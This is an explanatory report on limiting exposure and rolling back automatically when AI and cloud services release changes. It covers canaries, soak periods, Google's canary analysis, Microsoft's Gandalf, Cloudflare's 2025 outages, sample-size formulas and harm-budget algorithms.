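# Limiting exposure and rolling back automatically when AI systems are released to large numbers of users

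## What it means to limit a release and to reverse it

A company that runs an AI system for the public keeps changing it while people use it. It swaps in a newly trained model, rewrites the model's instructions, moves the service to other machines or adds a feature. Any of these changes can go wrong in ways that earlier testing did not show. The company can release a change to everyone at once, or it can release it to a few people first, watch what happens and keep the old version ready. Web companies released ordinary software in this gradual way long before chatbots existed, and most of the terms come from them.

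The *blast radius* of a faulty change is the number of people, requests or outside systems it can affect before someone stops it. A company can limit it with a *staged rollout*, releasing the change to larger and larger shares of users and deciding before each increase whether to continue. In *Use staggered deployment and release strategies*, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes releasing changes in waves of growing size, each starting on a single server.

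A *canary*, named after the birds that miners carried to warn them of gas, is a small release with a time limit. Engineers compare its results with those of a *control group*, the users or servers they have kept on the old version. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in its engineering handbook, treats this as a form of *A/B test*, a comparison of two versions that run at the same time for randomly chosen groups. People use a service differently on Sundays and Mondays, so a before-and-after comparison could mistake the effect of the day for an effect of the new version. Engineers usually use A/B tests to look for improvement and canaries to look for damage, but companies often check for both at once by naming *guardrail metrics*, measurements that must not worsen during a release, whatever else improves.

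Some faults take time to appear, so engineers hold a change at one level of exposure for a fixed *soak period*, which Microsoft calls "bake time". Microsoft advises that 24 hours, including a period of peak use, will expose most hidden bugs. For changes to an AI system's instructions, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends exposing 5–10% of traffic to the change for 24 to 48 hours. These rules of thumb suit faults that show up within one conversation, but a two-day soak could miss slower ones, such as a chatbot gradually encouraging a bad habit.

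A *rollback* returns users to the earlier version. A *rollback trigger* is a condition, set in advance, that pauses or reverses the release. For AI agents, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) gives alerts about leaked data and abnormal patterns of tool use as examples. In an *automatic rollback*, software starts the rollback without waiting for a person. *Canary Release*, an article on Martin Fowler's software site, credits the company IMVU with pioneering a version of this, in which a statistically significant fall in business measures triggered a rollback.

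### Ways to limit exposure

A company's own staff are the easiest group to try a release on first. Slack, the workplace messaging company, begins its production rollouts on servers that carry some of its internal workspaces, and has caught many problems there. Staff tolerate bugs and report them well, but they are adults who know what the product is supposed to do, so they are a poor sample of the public.

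Another method tests the new version without exposing any users to it. The company copies live requests, sends the copies to the new version, and discards or stores the answers, while users see only the old version's replies. Engineers call this shadow deployment, or teeing. It uses real questions, which invented tests seldom match. In a conversation, though, it soon stops being useful, because the user's next message responds to the old version's reply and doesn't show how the user would have reacted to the new one. The engineers also have to block any real actions, so that a copied refund request, for example, doesn't refund the customer twice.

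Microsoft describes opt-in testing as leaving the decision about risk to users. The volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts, which can bias the results. Releasing to a random share of all users avoids that bias and gives the cleanest comparison with a control group. Releasing by region or paid tier is easier to administer and confines a fault to one place or class of customer, though customers in different countries may differ for reasons unrelated to the change. Surfing Complexity's *The hidden trade-offs of fine-grained progressive rollouts* (2025) classes region-by-region rollout as coarse-grained.

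A company can also choose its first users by name. In June 2026 OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 models only to a "small group of trusted partners" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*). The US government had asked for the restriction, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Rollout To Trusted Partners Following US Government Request*, and OpenAI opposed making such previews a permanent requirement. A staggered public release followed in July. The concern was what the models could do when they worked properly, which a canary release meant to catch bugs would not address.

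Two further limits restrict how much the system can do, regardless of who uses it. A cap on use, such as a maximum number of messages per conversation or per day, limits how much any one person can receive. Limits on an *agent*, a model that acts through other software, can restrict which accounts it opens, require a person's approval for certain actions, and cap the number of steps it takes. With agents, the number of users understates how many people a failure can affect, since one user's agent can send a thousand emails to people who never signed up to use the system.

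*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Airbnb combined several of these methods when it rebuilt its customer-support assistant. The old assistant used one large model both to decide what to do and to write the reply. The new one uses a large model to decide and a smaller model to write. The deciding model may take at most three steps before a reply, and ordinary software rejects any action card not selected from the permitted list. The engineers began by running the new assistant on copied traffic. They had already set launch conditions, including at least 90% correct answers, no more than 1% bad responses, and nine in ten replies within 10 seconds. One development version passed the checks for correctness and grounding in sources but failed an internal risk test, and the team did not widen the release.

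At the 5% stage, 1,346 users had the new assistant and 1,328 served as the control group. The share of replies that offered to connect the user to a human fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. This could have meant that the assistant was keeping people from human help they needed, so the team also checked how often users actually reached a human. That rate was nearly steady, at 8.20% against 8.56%. The test group, kept small for safety, was too small to show whether more people solved their problem unaided, which was presumably what the business cared about most. The estimate was a gain of 5.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2 to a gain of 12. The company then expanded by region and language, keeping the old system available as a fallback.

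### What can change, and how to undo it

The way back depends on which part of the product the company altered.

| What changes | Usual way to reverse it |
|---|---|
| Model weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's answers | Send users back to the previous model |
| System prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model ahead of the user's messages | Restore the old text, or patch the new one by adding or deleting lines |
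| Surrounding software, such as search, filters and memory | Reinstall the earlier version, or write and ship a fix |
| Serving hardware and its settings | Move traffic back to the machines or settings that worked |
| A new feature | Switch it off and leave the rest alone |

Turning off a feature is the quickest of these if engineers have put it behind a *feature flag*, a setting that switches it on or off. AWS points out that they can then withdraw the feature without rolling anything back. Returning to an old model can be nearly as fast if the old model is still running. Google describes keeping two complete copies of a service, one live and one on standby, and rolling back by sending traffic to the other copy. This requires twice the resources, which is a serious drawback when the service is a large AI model.

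Rolling back a release is harder when its parts depend on one another. A new model may come with a new prompt and a rebuilt search index, and the old model may work badly with either. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) therefore argues that a company should record and restore the whole configuration, never the model alone. Airbnb instead kept the parts separate enough to roll back only the one at fault. Both approaches require a record of which versions ran together.

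A patch or fix differs from a rollback because it puts users on a version that nobody has yet run in public. Google's engineers warn that finding and repairing a defect while the faulty version stays live will almost certainly prolong the harm. Even a one-line change to a prompt may not be harmless. TechTarget's *SREs map uncharted territory with LLMOps* (2025) quotes Microsoft vice president Brendan Burns as saying that in these systems the prompt "is the code", and that any change to it can have a large effect on quality. Under Microsoft's general rules for urgent fixes, a fix for the most severe class of bug may go straight to the affected servers, a fix for the next class must first be released to the company's own staff, and all other fixes go through every stage.

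Software on people's own devices is harder to roll back because the company has less control over when those devices update. A rollback also doesn't undo what has already happened, such as an email the system sent or advice a user read.

### A working formula for harm

*Detection time* runs from the first user's exposure to a faulty version until the deployer recognises that something is wrong. *Reversal time* runs from then until users no longer have that version.

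harm = users × share exposed × extra rate of harm per user per day × (detection time + reversal time)

It closely resembles the formula for ranking risks that Brown gives Google's cloud customers in *Know thy enemy*. That formula multiplies the time to detect and repair a fault by how many times it occurs per year and by the percentage of users it affects. Brown cautions that the inputs are at best averages from observed data and more often estimates from intuition and experience, and advises aiming only for values likely to be within a factor of ten of the truth.

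A change to a service with 100 million users might harm an extra 1 in 100,000 of the users who have it each day. If 1% of users have the change for one day in total, the expected number of extra cases is 100,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.00001 × 1 = 10. If all users have it for four days, the expected number is 100,000,000 × 1 × 0.00001 × 4 = 4,000. Limiting the share of users reduces the number by a factor of 100, and shortening the time reduces it by a factor of 4.

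Releasing to a smaller share of users makes some harms slower to detect. Suppose the same harm already befalls 1 in 10,000 users a day for other reasons. The million people in the canary would then produce about 100 cases on a normal day, give or take 10 by chance, so the 10 extra cases a day would be hard to distinguish from chance variation. The excess would take about nine days to reach three times the chance variation, by which point it would amount to 90 people. With everyone on the new version, it would reach that threshold in roughly two hours, also after about 90 people. A small first group therefore does not reduce the number of cases needed to detect a rare harm that is easy to mistake for the usual background. It does reduce the number of people harmed while nobody is looking at the figures, managers are arguing about them, or engineers are restoring the old version, because each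 such day adds 10 cases instead of 1,000. It also preserves a control group, without which the two-hour estimate for a full release is optimistic.

Slack has tried to limit both how long a bad release affects customers and what share of its servers the release reaches. Slack's *Deploy Safety* reports that the company's own changes had triggered 73% of the incidents that customers noticed. The company set goals of detecting and repairing faults automatically within 10 minutes and catching bad releases before they reached 10% of its servers. By January 2025, the hours of customer impact had fallen 90% from their peak in early 2024, with a sharp drop after automatic rollbacks were introduced. Other safety projects were running at the same time, so the rollbacks can't account for the whole decline, but the timing suggests they contributed a good deal.

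The formula counts cases but doesn't measure how bad each one is. It also leaves out the harm that waiting can cause if the new version fixes something dangerous in the old one. How much caution is justified depends on the service. Taylor (2019), in *Shrinking the impact of production incidents using SRE principles*, suggests that releasing to everyone at once may be acceptable for a service that has to work 90% of the time, while a target of 99.95% could justify gradual rollouts and automatic rollback.

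### Why AI releases are harder to judge

All of this assumes that a person or program can tell a bad release from a good one. This is often easy with ordinary software, because servers record when pages load slowly or fail to load. But an AI model can return a fluent answer on time and still be wrong. It may also answer the same question differently when asked again, so one bad reply proves little about the version that produced it.

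The main point of *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models* (Burns, 2025), a talk at the engineering conference SREcon, is that there is rarely a clean "working" or "broken" signal. Any change to a model or prompt may make some responses better and others worse, so only a measurement across many responses can show whether the system got worse overall. Burns's team, which built Microsoft's Azure Copilot assistant, still tracked errors and delays, but could no longer use them to judge whether the assistant was right, so it relied on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. These ratings were also unreliable, because an outage elsewhere in Microsoft's cloud made users grumpy and lowered the assistant's ratings.

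The team also had language models write tens of thousands of test cases and grade the results. Some engineers at the conference doubted that a model's grades could be trusted. Niall Murphy, a co-author of Google's book on reliability, disputed part of Burns's answer, but the two agreed that there was too much testing for people to do alone and that people had to check the output at some stage.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared five pairs of older and newer open models. Each pair came from the same family, and the newer model was 4 to 20 percentage points more accurate on average. On a set of 164 programming problems, the older models solved between 43 and 125, and each newer model failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and the problem set was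 small, so the rates may not carry over to large commercial systems. But the pattern matches Burns's account, and it shows that average accuracy can rise even when the product stops working for some users.

Sheng and Lu also looked for a warning sign that would identify those failures as they happened, but no single one worked across tasks and updates. Sending the riskiest-looking 10% of requests back to the older model corrected some answers but lost others that the newer model would have got right. An update to a live product, Airbnb's assistant, also brought both gains and losses. On copied traffic, the rebuilt assistant stopped citing support actions that did not exist, an error in 2.14% of the old system's replies, but its score for style and tone dropped from 76.2 to 68.5 and it repeated itself more. Somebody had to decide that this was an improvement, and an automatic trigger needs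 that decision in advance, as a number. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) notes that research on canaries developed around software judged by engagement or system measurements, and that there is little formal work on how well its methods apply to models whose incoming data keeps shifting.

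## Automatic rollback in cloud software: Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare

Canaries and automatic rollback work best on web services that answer huge numbers of similar requests and log every failure, the kind of software engineers invented them for. Google has found that most of its incidents begin when someone releases new software or new settings, so there are many failures to catch.

### Comparing two groups at once

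Google's engineers compare a canary with its control group over the same period, using a few measurements such as the share of requests that fail and how long replies take. If the results are similar, the release continues to a larger group. If the canary's results are clearly worse, the release software pauses the release and rolls it back, or alerts a person to investigate.

Google's handbook gives the example of a new version with a bug that makes 20% of requests fail. If only 5% of traffic goes to that version, the failures come to 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1% of all requests. This is far less damage than a full release would cause, but it is easier to miss because a 1% error rate across a whole service can look like ordinary trouble. The monitoring therefore has to record which version handled each request, so that engineers can see that the error rate is 20% in the new version (the canary)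 and almost zero in the control group.

A company without such records might move everyone to the new version and compare the results with the previous day's. If a shared database slowed down ten minutes after the release, the new version would appear to be at fault, even though the old one would have slowed down too. Google concedes that releasing to everyone may reveal a fault sooner, because the errors come in a large spike, but the fault then affects every user until engineers reverse the release.

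Comparing a canary with a control group can also miss a fault. The canary and control groups usually share databases and networks, so a faulty canary can overload something both depend on. Both groups then perform worse, and the comparison shows little difference. Google advises also checking the whole service against fixed targets.

### Size, time and the choice of metric

Engineers need a larger canary to find a subtler fault. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests a second and normally fails 1 in 1,000 of them. A 5% canary would handle 15,000 requests in five minutes, and about 15 would fail even if nothing were wrong. Google's 20% bug would make about 3,000 fail, which would be obvious without statistics. But a bug that raised the failure rate from 0.10% to 0.12% would add only 3 failures, less than the chance variation of about 4. The same canary would have to run for about 75 minutes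 before the excess reached three times the chance variation.

The engineers could use a bigger canary instead, but that exposes more users. A longer canary delays the release and anything waiting behind it. A team that releases every day can't give each release a week-long canary unless it runs several at once. Google strongly advises against this because overlapping changes contaminate one another's results and engineers lose track of what is running where. Many performance faults appear only under heavy load, so a canary run at a quiet time of day may miss them.

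Adding more metrics doesn't solve this, because somebody has to decide what counts as acceptable for each one, and each can cause false alarms. Engineers who see too many false alarms start to ignore the canary or switch it off. Google suggests ranking metrics by how well they reflect problems users would notice, and keeping perhaps a dozen at most. For a website, failed requests and slow replies are good choices, but processor use is a poor one because it can rise without hurting anybody.

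Even a good metric can fail if it covers the wrong period. If a canary lasts 30 minutes and the metric counts errors over the past hour, errors from before the release will count against the new version. Some metrics also need more data than a small canary provides. Google therefore judges the first, smallest stage only on obvious signs such as crashes and failed requests, and adds subtler metrics as the canary grows. It leaves the size of each step to engineers' judgement, though statistical rules for calculating it also exist.

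### Letting software give the verdict

Few engineers want to do this analysis by hand several times a day. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the system Google built to automate it for teams across the company. At the time, the system evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day.

The release software sets up a canary and specifies which two groups of machines the service should compare and over what period. The service needs at least five minutes of data. It runs a set of checks, each comparing one measurement between the two groups, and a single failed check fails the release. The service returns PASS or FAIL, or NONE if it could not reach a verdict. The designers left out confidence scores because each team's release software would have needed its own rule for when a score was bad enough to act on. The service does not change the product itself, so the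 release software acts on the verdict by continuing the release, rolling it back or alerting a person.

The hard part is deciding how large a difference matters. Most teams don't set this threshold themselves, so the service bases it on the results of the same checks in earlier releases of the program, giving more weight to recent and similar ones. If a measurement usually jumps during a release, the service learns to ignore the jump. If engineers keep retrying a failed release, the service also eventually treats the dangerous behaviour as normal. Some engineers have also disregarded a FAIL and released a broken version.

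The service can also flag a good release as faulty. Davidovič and Beyer give the example of a new version that takes twice as long to handle each request but does a significantly better job. The service would flag the delay as a fault in every region. A company that replaced a chatbot's model with a slower but more capable one could run into the same problem.

Davidovič and Beyer say the service's benefit was hard to measure. The team considered ignoring some of the service's failed verdicts to see what happened, but expected the results to be too noisy because many things affect how bad an outage gets. Later analysis suggested that the service had probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough to need a formal review, and that groups not using it had noticeably more of them. That comparison is weak evidence, because the groups that chose to use the service may have been more careful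 to begin with.

### Finding the release at fault

Google's service is given the change to evaluate in advance, but a fault can also appear while many releases are under way. By 2018, engineers were starting more than 300 rollouts a day in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and on a typical day about 45% of server clusters received more than one. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system Microsoft built to work out which release, if any, had caused a fault. According to Microsoft, the system runs alongside simpler monitors that each track one component. Those monitors can miss a fault that crashes only one or two machines in each cluster but affects clusters around the world.

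Gandalf takes in performance measurements such as memory use, failure signals such as crashes and restarts, and records of which update reached which machine and when. It groups error messages that describe the same fault and uses the past 30 days of data to forecast how often each fault should occur. If the actual count is more than four standard deviations from the forecast, Gandalf looks for a release that could have caused the fault.

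It does this by a kind of vote. A fault on a machine counts as a vote against every component that engineers had updated on that machine beforehand. It counts as a veto in favour of any component that they updated afterwards, since a later update can't have caused it. Gandalf adds up the votes and vetoes for each component across all the machines and calculates a score:

score = Σ wᵢ × log((Pᵢ − B + 1) / (B + 1))

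Pᵢ is the number of votes in a given period after the update, and B is the number of vetoes from the 72 hours before it. The periods are the first hour, the first 24 hours, the first 72 hours and the whole time since the update, with weights (wᵢ) of 8, 4, 2 and 1. A fault in the first hour counts most because it falls into all four periods. If 30 faults appeared in the first hour after an update and none before it, the score would be 15 × log(31), or about 52 with natural logarithms. If 10 faults appeared in the first hour and 20 had appeared in the 72 hours before the update, the score would be 15 × log(11/21), or about −10, and Gandalf would look for another cause.

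Timing alone can't distinguish between components released the same morning, so Gandalf also checks what share of the machines with the fault were getting the suspect update, and rules the update out if the share is below 80%. Li and colleagues report that adding this check raised the share of correct alarms by 77%. Gandalf then attributes the fault to the remaining component with the highest score. It reduces the scores of older releases so that it doesn't keep attributing new faults to them.

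In the last step, Gandalf counts the clusters, machines and customers affected, and a statistical classifier trained on past releases returns "go" or "no-go". A no-go automatically stops the rollout and sends the evidence to the team responsible. This prevents the fault from spreading, but machines that already have the new version still need a rollback or a fix.

Gandalf runs a quick analysis of the hour before and after each update, which takes about five minutes, and a slower analysis covering 30 days, which takes about three hours. One network software update crashed machines 24 to 72 hours after they received it, because an installation script did not account for one hardware revision. A 24-hour soak would have ended just as the crashes began. Gandalf traced the crashes to the right update even though many others were going out to the same clusters.

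Engineers didn't always trust Gandalf's decisions. When it stopped an update to the service that manages computing resources, the team judged from experience that their change hadn't caused the failures, and the release manager let the update continue. Gandalf stopped it again at the next stage. The team then investigated more thoroughly and found that their update was the cause. They had released a fix by the time customers in the pilot regions reported problems.

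Li and colleagues report that Gandalf caught 155 critical failures during 2018 in updates to the machines that run customers' software. Its *precision*, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 92.4%, and its *recall*, the share of real faults that it caught, was 100%. This recall figure means only that no bad release caused a severe outage, so smaller faults may have got through.

For the services that manage those machines, Li and colleagues report 94.9% precision and 99.8% recall. They also report 39 alarms, of which 2 were false, and 2 missed faults. By the usual formula, recall would be 37 ÷ (37 + 2), or 94.9%. The 99.8% matches the share of about 1,200 releases in which Gandalf missed nothing, which gives a higher figure because most releases had no fault to miss. Even 94.9% is a strong record. Gandalf also stopped 99.2% of the suspect updates to customers' machines before they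 reached full production.

The time needed to deploy an update across Azure fell by more than half despite the extra checking, largely because engineers no longer had to email one another to find out whether an alarm was real.

### Two changes that skipped the stages

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between many of the world's websites and their visitors, already had automatic rollback for software when it suffered two global outages in late 2025. Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues explain how it works in *Scaling with safety*. Each team sets limits for its service, such as requiring that fewer than 0.1% of requests return a server error. If a new version breaks a limit, the release software can reverse it before anyone knows which service has failed. Engineers check the limits against data from past incidents to see how quickly they would have worked. New software goes first to Cloudflare's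 own staff, then to customers on free plans, then to everyone else.

Changes to settings did not go through these stages. Cloudflare could send them to its whole network in seconds, which is useful when an attack is under way.

The outage of 18 November began with a file used by a machine-learning model that estimates whether each visitor to a website is a bot. The file lists the traits, or features, that the model considers. Cloudflare rebuilt it every five minutes and sent it across its network, because people who run bots keep changing their tactics. According to Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025), engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC, and the query that built the file began to return duplicate rows. The file, which normally listed about 60 features, now exceeded the traffic software's limit of 200, and the software crashed instead of rejecting it. Most of the network's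 core traffic stopped. ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet outages, listed OpenAI, Anthropic and X among the services affected.

On 5 December, Cloudflare engineers were hurrying to protect customers from a security flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, and began a staged rollout of a change that let Cloudflare inspect more of each incoming request. An internal testing tool couldn't handle this change, so they switched the tool off using a system that changes settings everywhere at once. Nobody had used that off switch on this type of rule before, and it exposed a bug that had been in the older traffic software for years. Cloudflare (2025) reported that websites accounting for about 28% of its web traffic returned errors.

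| | 18 November 2025 | 5 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First errors (UTC) | 11:28 | 08:47 |
| Automatic detection | 11:31 | 08:50 |
| Main fault reversed | 14:30 | 09:12 |
| All services normal | 17:06 | 09:12 |
| Detection time | About 3 minutes | About 3 minutes |
| Reversal time | About 3 hours | About 22 minutes |

The November times come from the post-mortem's timeline. The post-mortem's opening paragraph gives 11:20 as the time of the first failures, and Cloudflare later said the outage lasted about two hours and ten minutes.

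Detection was quick in both cases, but engineers took much longer to reverse the fault in November because they couldn't identify the cause at first. The database change was going out gradually, so a query might reach an updated part of the database or an old one. Every five minutes the network could receive a good file or a bad one, and it kept recovering and failing again. Staging had limited the number of database machines with the change, but every bad file still went to the whole network. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate systems, happened to go down at the same time. The engineers suspected an attack, and only at 13:37 did they concentrate on restoring an old file. If a small group of servers had received each new file first, those servers would have failed while the others kept working, and engineers would have had clear evidence that the file was the cause.

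Cloudflare's security also slowed the engineers by locking some of them out of tools they needed. Customers had trouble logging in because the login page depended on one of the services that had failed.

After the first outage, Cloudflare promised to release settings more gradually, but it had not finished the work when the second outage happened. In *Code Orange* (2025), published on 19 December, the company prioritized this work over everything else, calling it "Fail Small". It acknowledged that changing the whole network almost instantly is "rarely necessary" and set a deadline of the end of March 2026.

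Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced on 1 May that the programme was complete. In most cases, the company's own changes to settings now go out in stages, with automatic rollback. If a server receives a file it can't read, it should keep using the last good one, and if there isn't one, it should let traffic through without the feature that uses the file. Some updates go first to separate copies of a service that handle only free customers, which limits the damage but puts more of the risk on those customers. Cloudflare also set up backup access to 18 important internal services, and more than 200 staff practised the emergency procedures in April.

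Cloudflare expects that a repeat of November's bad file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. That is plausible, though it is the company's own prediction. The Fail Small programme also included an attempt to automate the removal of customers' internet addresses from the network, which staff had done by hand. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) describes how this attempt caused a smaller outage in February.

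### When software can be left to reverse a release

Automatic rollback might have shortened the 5 December outage from 25 minutes to four or five. The alarm came after three minutes, and once engineers reversed the change, the old setting took about a minute to reach the whole network. But the software would have had to identify which change to reverse. The most direct way to do that is to compare servers that have the change with a control group that doesn't, and no control group remains once a change has reached every server. Gandalf's voting can help, but it also depends on updates reaching different machines at different times.

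A company planning a rollback also needs an old version that is ready to use and enough capacity for everyone who comes back. On 18 November Cloudflare had to stop producing new files, insert an old one by hand and restart its traffic software. So many customers then tried to log in at once that the control panel slowed down again until about 15:30.

Automatic rollback is more practical when a false alarm does little harm. Davidovič and Beyer point out that a false alarm usually leads to a pause or a rollback, which is much less trouble than waking an engineer at four in the morning. But a pause can also hold up other work. Cloudflare found that each automatic halt in one of its systems for configuring servers blocked all the changes behind it until a person found the cause. A halt can also prolong a danger that the new version would remove. When Microsoft had to protect millions of machines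 from Meltdown and Spectre, two serious flaws in computer processors, it set Gandalf to miss as few faults as possible and accepted more false alarms, because it had enough engineers to check each one quickly.

Above all, the failures have to appear quickly and in a form that software can count. During the November outage, some of Cloudflare's customers were still on an older version of its traffic software, which didn't crash when it received the oversized file. It gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots turned away large numbers of real people. A trigger that counted server errors would not have gone off, because the servers were still answering requests.

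## Algorithms that decide how many users to expose

LinkedIn once let its staff decide how large to make each step of a release, as Google does. In 2015, they chose more than 300 different sequences of steps for their experiments. According to *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018), the average experiment took four steps of about six days each, and staff waited almost as long at 5% of users as at 50%. *SQR* stands for speed, quality and risk, which LinkedIn wanted to balance by following a rule. Any such rule has to determine how many users engineers need in order to notice a fault, and how many they can expose before the damage becomes unacceptable.

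### How many users a test needs

OpenAI estimated, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Suppose that a chatbot has 500 million weekly users, that 0.15% of them show such signs on the old version, and that a new version raises the rate to 0.18%. The standard formula for the number of users in each group is:

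n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the test's *power*, its chance of detecting a rise of this size, at 80%. The formula gives about 287,000 users in each group, which is under 0.06% of all users. In one week the control group would produce about 431 cases and the canary about 517, so the test would add about 86 cases, compared with 150,000 a week from a full launch.

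With 80% power, one such fault in five would still go undetected. Raising the power to 95% would take about 476,000 users in each group and add about 143 cases. That is still under 0.1% of users, so a company this large has little reason to settle for 80%.

The calculation holds only if the company can count the cases correctly. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change its figures considerably, and that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of them. If another 0.15% of users in each group were wrongly flagged, detecting the same rise would take about 548,000 users per group. A rise may also not mean harm, since people might confide more in a chatbot that listens better. Somebody would have to read the conversations to find out, and even the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another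 only 71–77% of the time.

Detecting a change in a common event takes far fewer users. For example, for a measurement that averages about 0.8, Uber's engineers need about 18,000 users across both groups to be 90% confident that a new feature hasn't shifted it by more than 3%.

If a canary produces no cases, engineers can use the *rule of three* to estimate how high the true rate could still be. When the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n users is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so with 95% confidence the true rate is no higher than that. A test on 10,000 users with no cases is therefore still consistent with a rate of 3 in 10,000, or 150,000 cases among 500 million users. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million users without a case.

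In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small test to forecast risk across a much larger number of questions. For each test question, they estimated the probability of a harmful answer, even if the model nearly always refused. They then fitted a line to how the risk rose among the ten riskiest questions and extended it to the larger number. Using between 100 and 1,000 questions, they forecast the risk of the worst question among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

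This could help a company decide whether to start a canary at all, but it assumes that users will ask the same kinds of question as the testers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that rewording a question without changing its meaning could shift the probability of a harmful answer by a factor of 100 or more, so a result for any single question is fragile. Estimates across many questions predicted the risk on new ones much better.

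### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

The figure of 287,000 assumes that engineers check the results once, when the test is over. If users may be coming to harm, engineers will want to check every day or every minute. When nothing is wrong, an ordinary test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty, and each extra check makes a false alarm more likely. Ten independent checks would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40. When data accumulates during a test, each check includes the earlier data, so the false-alarm rate still rises with each check, but more slowly than if the checks were independent.

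Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) had seen developers at Netflix make the mistake of repeatedly checking statistical tests designed to be checked once. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, they ran 100 simulations of two identical versions, checking for a difference after every new pair of observations until each group had 5,000. Two ordinary tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the simulations, when a single check should have produced about five.

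A *sequential test* avoids this by requiring stronger evidence at each check, so that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 5% however many times engineers check. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) developed such tests for the dashboards that companies use to follow A/B tests. The sequential test that Lindon and his co-authors used raised no false alarms in the same 100 simulations, but its margin of error is wider. With 1,000 observations, the formulas give a margin of about 8.7 percentage points either side of the measured distribution, compared with 4.3 for a test that engineers run only once.

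That extra caution requires more users. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, give a formula for the sequential test they developed at Uber. By that formula, the test in the chatbot example would need about 460,000 users per group for 80% power, compared with 287,000 for a single look, but the alarm would go off after about 285,000 users on average, and engineers could stop then. If the new version were much worse than expected, they would find out much earlier, while an engineer who had promised to look only once would have to leave it running.

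Netflix's test can detect problems quickly when events are frequent. In one canary, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device. In another, it took 65 seconds to detect that videos were starting more slowly. Netflix's earlier method would have needed 30 minutes or more. The new test also compares the whole distribution of waiting times instead of only the average, because a few very long waits matter more to viewers than a tiny delay for everyone. Similarly, a chatbot's average rating could stay the same while its worst replies got worse.

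Sequential tests can still raise too many false alarms if engineers count the same person many times, such as an Uber customer who opens the app repeatedly or a distressed person who has a dozen conversations with a chatbot. Zhao, Liu and Deb found that treating such visits as independent pushed the false alarm rate above its intended limit. They corrected this by dividing users into ten sets and measuring how much the result changed when they left out each set in turn.

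### Spending a budget of harm

A test can show engineers when to stop a release, but they have to choose the size of the first group before they have any results. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) presents an algorithm that chooses how many users to expose at each stage. The company sets a limit on the total harm it will accept during the release and a maximum probability of exceeding that limit. The algorithm then exposes as many users as it can within those constraints.

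The harm to each user in the canary is the difference between that user's outcome on the new version and the outcome they would have had on the old one. Nobody can observe both, so the algorithm uses the control group to estimate the difference. It also divides the allowed probability of exceeding the harm limit among the stages. If the company allows a 5% chance of exceeding the limit over ten equal stages, each stage gets 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or about 0.5%.

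Before each stage, the algorithm combines the results so far with any earlier expectations about the new version. It predicts the total harm by the end of the stage as a bell curve whose centre and width depend on m, the number of users exposed. Setting the probability that total harm will exceed the budget equal to the maximum allowed for that stage gives a quadratic equation in m. The algorithm exposes the largest whole number of users that keeps the probability within that maximum, up to half of all users. If no number does, it exposes nobody.

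In the simulations that Li, Mao and Bojinov used to test spending, 500 users arrived at each of ten stages, the budget was a loss of 500 points on some measure of quality, and the company allowed a 5% chance of exceeding it. The algorithm began with almost no idea how the two versions compared. With the 5% spread evenly over the stages, the condition for the first one is:

500 / √(200m² + 20m) ≥ 2.57

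The 200m² reflects uncertainty about the average effect of the new version, and the 20m reflects ordinary variation between users. The largest m that works is 13, or 2.6% of the 500 users. If those 13 did exactly as well as the control group, the second stage could include 206 users, because the estimate of the average effect would be much less uncertain. The third stage could include the maximum of 250. If each of the 13 did two points worse than the control group, the second stage could include only 104.

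Li, Mao and Bojinov ran each variant of this simulation 5,000 times. The algorithm went over budget about 1.2% of the time, well under the 5% allowed, including when outcomes were yes-or-no or had many extreme values. It failed to stay within the limit when the new version got worse at every stage, because it predicts the next stage from the earlier ones. A chatbot that gradually encouraged dependence could cause this pattern.

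They also tried a version that started out harmful and improved as engineers repaired it. With a small budget, the release could get stuck before reaching half the users. Holding back part of the budget for later stages made the whole release faster, because some budget was left once the repairs worked. When they applied the method to summary figures from a six-stage release at LinkedIn, one of the schedules that held back budget roughly matched the steps LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen without an explicit budget. A company could therefore use the method to work out how much risk it had implicitly accepted in past releases.

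LinkedIn's earlier SQR system uses a simpler measure:

risk = relative change in a metric × share of users the feature affects × share exposed

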